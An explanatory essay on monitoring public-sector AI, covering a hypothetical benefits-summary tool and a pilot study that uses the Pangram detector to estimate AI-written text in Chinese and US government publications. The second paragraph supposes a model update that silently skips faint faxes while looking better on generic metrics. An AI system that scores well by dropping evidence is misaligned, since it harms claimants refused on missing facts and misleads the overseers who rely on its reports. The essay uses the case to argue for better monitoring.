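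If a quarter of files contain such evidence, the reviewer has to read about 200 files a month. At 20 minutes each, that takes 67 hours, nearly half of one person's job. The agency couldn't do this for every need, so it would have to choose the needs where a miss does the most harm.

Suppose the supplier updates the model in March, and the new version skips faint faxes. The summaries get shorter, caseworkers finish sooner and like the tool more, and the supplier can truthfully report that every sentence is accurate. These results would count as the best quarter yet under the generic plan. Under the other plan, the reviewer finds 11 misses out of 50, and caseworkers start reading the faxes again before the next refusals go out.

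Good monitoring can also uncover needs that nobody stated. The plan doesn't count missing evidence from employers or carers, but replies to the question in the refusal letter might mention it. The agency could then add a requirement, though a supplier that has met a vague contract may charge for the change. Later checks can partly make up for weak requirements if someone looks for faults outside the plan and has the power to act on them. Amsterdam's pilot revealed the faults in Smart Check because the city had decided which errors to count. The Brazilian team had recorded no success criteria to check its classifier against.

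### Estimating AI use from what governments publish

In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, a pilot study presented at a workshop in Seoul, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) monitor adoption by looking for signs of AI-assisted writing in documents that governments publish. They call the method a "primitive" because anyone can run the same small measurement on any set of public documents and combine it with other evidence.

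One study covers 3,068 documents from 2021, 2024, 2025 and the first months of 2026, drawn from six Chinese and four American sources. The researchers ran each document through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector that splits a text into passages, classifies each one and reports the fraction of the text it attributes to AI. They used the 2021 documents as a baseline because few people had language models then.

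In 2021 the scores were close to zero for every source. By 2026 the average was 7 per cent for the Chinese sources (with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 12) and 5 per cent for the American ones (1 to 11). Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. These are some of the results for 2026:

| Source | Documents | Average share attributed to AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
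| China's internet regulator | 100 | 13% | 7–19% |
| China's science ministry | 42 | 11% | 2–21% |
| *Military Review*, a US Army journal | 35 | 10% | 4–17% |
| News from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | 13 | 8% | 0–20% |
| US Federal Register documents that mention AI | 86 | No signal | |
| White House science office | 5 | No signal | |

Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest that American officials' AI writing appears mostly in publications some way from policymaking, while Chinese officials' AI writing appears in publications closer to it. The sample is too small for much confidence in this difference. For example, it includes five documents from the White House science office, which are too few to show that its staff don't use AI. Each source also counts equally in its country's average, so those five documents have as much weight as the 86 from the Federal Register. The intervals for the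 two countries overlap almost entirely, so the figures don't show that either government uses more AI.

Serving officers and defence researchers write most of the essays in *Military Review*, so a high score may reflect the habits of individual authors more than any use of AI by the Army.

The study gives no error rate for its detector, Pangram, on these documents. The near-zero scores for 2021 are good evidence that Pangram rarely mistakes older official prose for AI, but they don't show how much AI text it misses now, especially after an official has edited it. Atkinson and O'Bryan checked 200 documents, but only to see whether their software had collected the text properly. Pangram has done well in independent tests, though evidence on its performance in Chinese comes mainly from its maker, which also helped to fund the study. Researchers could test the detector directly by asking officials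 in both countries for documents they had written with and without AI, then counting its mistakes.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could check only published writing. It would miss the benefits assistant's summaries, which stay in the claimant's file. Allegheny County could score every family reported to its hotline without any sign of this appearing in a press release, but an announcement that a press officer tidied up with a chatbot would be counted.

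### Who would use the estimate?

Atkinson and O'Bryan say journalists, academics, campaign groups and other governments could run the measurement without inside access. They suggest using it to check official lists of AI uses, particularly since the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish one, and to study whether export controls slow governments' adoption of AI. An organisation could test the same sources every month and look more closely at any whose score jumps. Atkinson and O'Bryan warn against accusing anyone based on a single document, and worry that rival governments could treat a rising score as a reason to speed up their own adoption.

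These uses are plausible, but the paper doesn't report asking any of these people what they need, and their needs probably differ. An auditor checking an agency's list wants to find tools that affect decisions, and most of those tools don't write public documents. A journalist may want to know about one particular speech, but Atkinson and O'Bryan advise against making that kind of claim. A researcher studying trends over several years seems most likely to benefit, and would first want a published error rate.

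A short pilot paper can reasonably come before such interviews, since its charts give people something to react to. Before anyone pays for a monthly version, its makers could show the charts to five auditors and five reporters. They could ask each one to describe a recent investigation into a government's use of AI and identify the step where a score like this would have changed what they did next.
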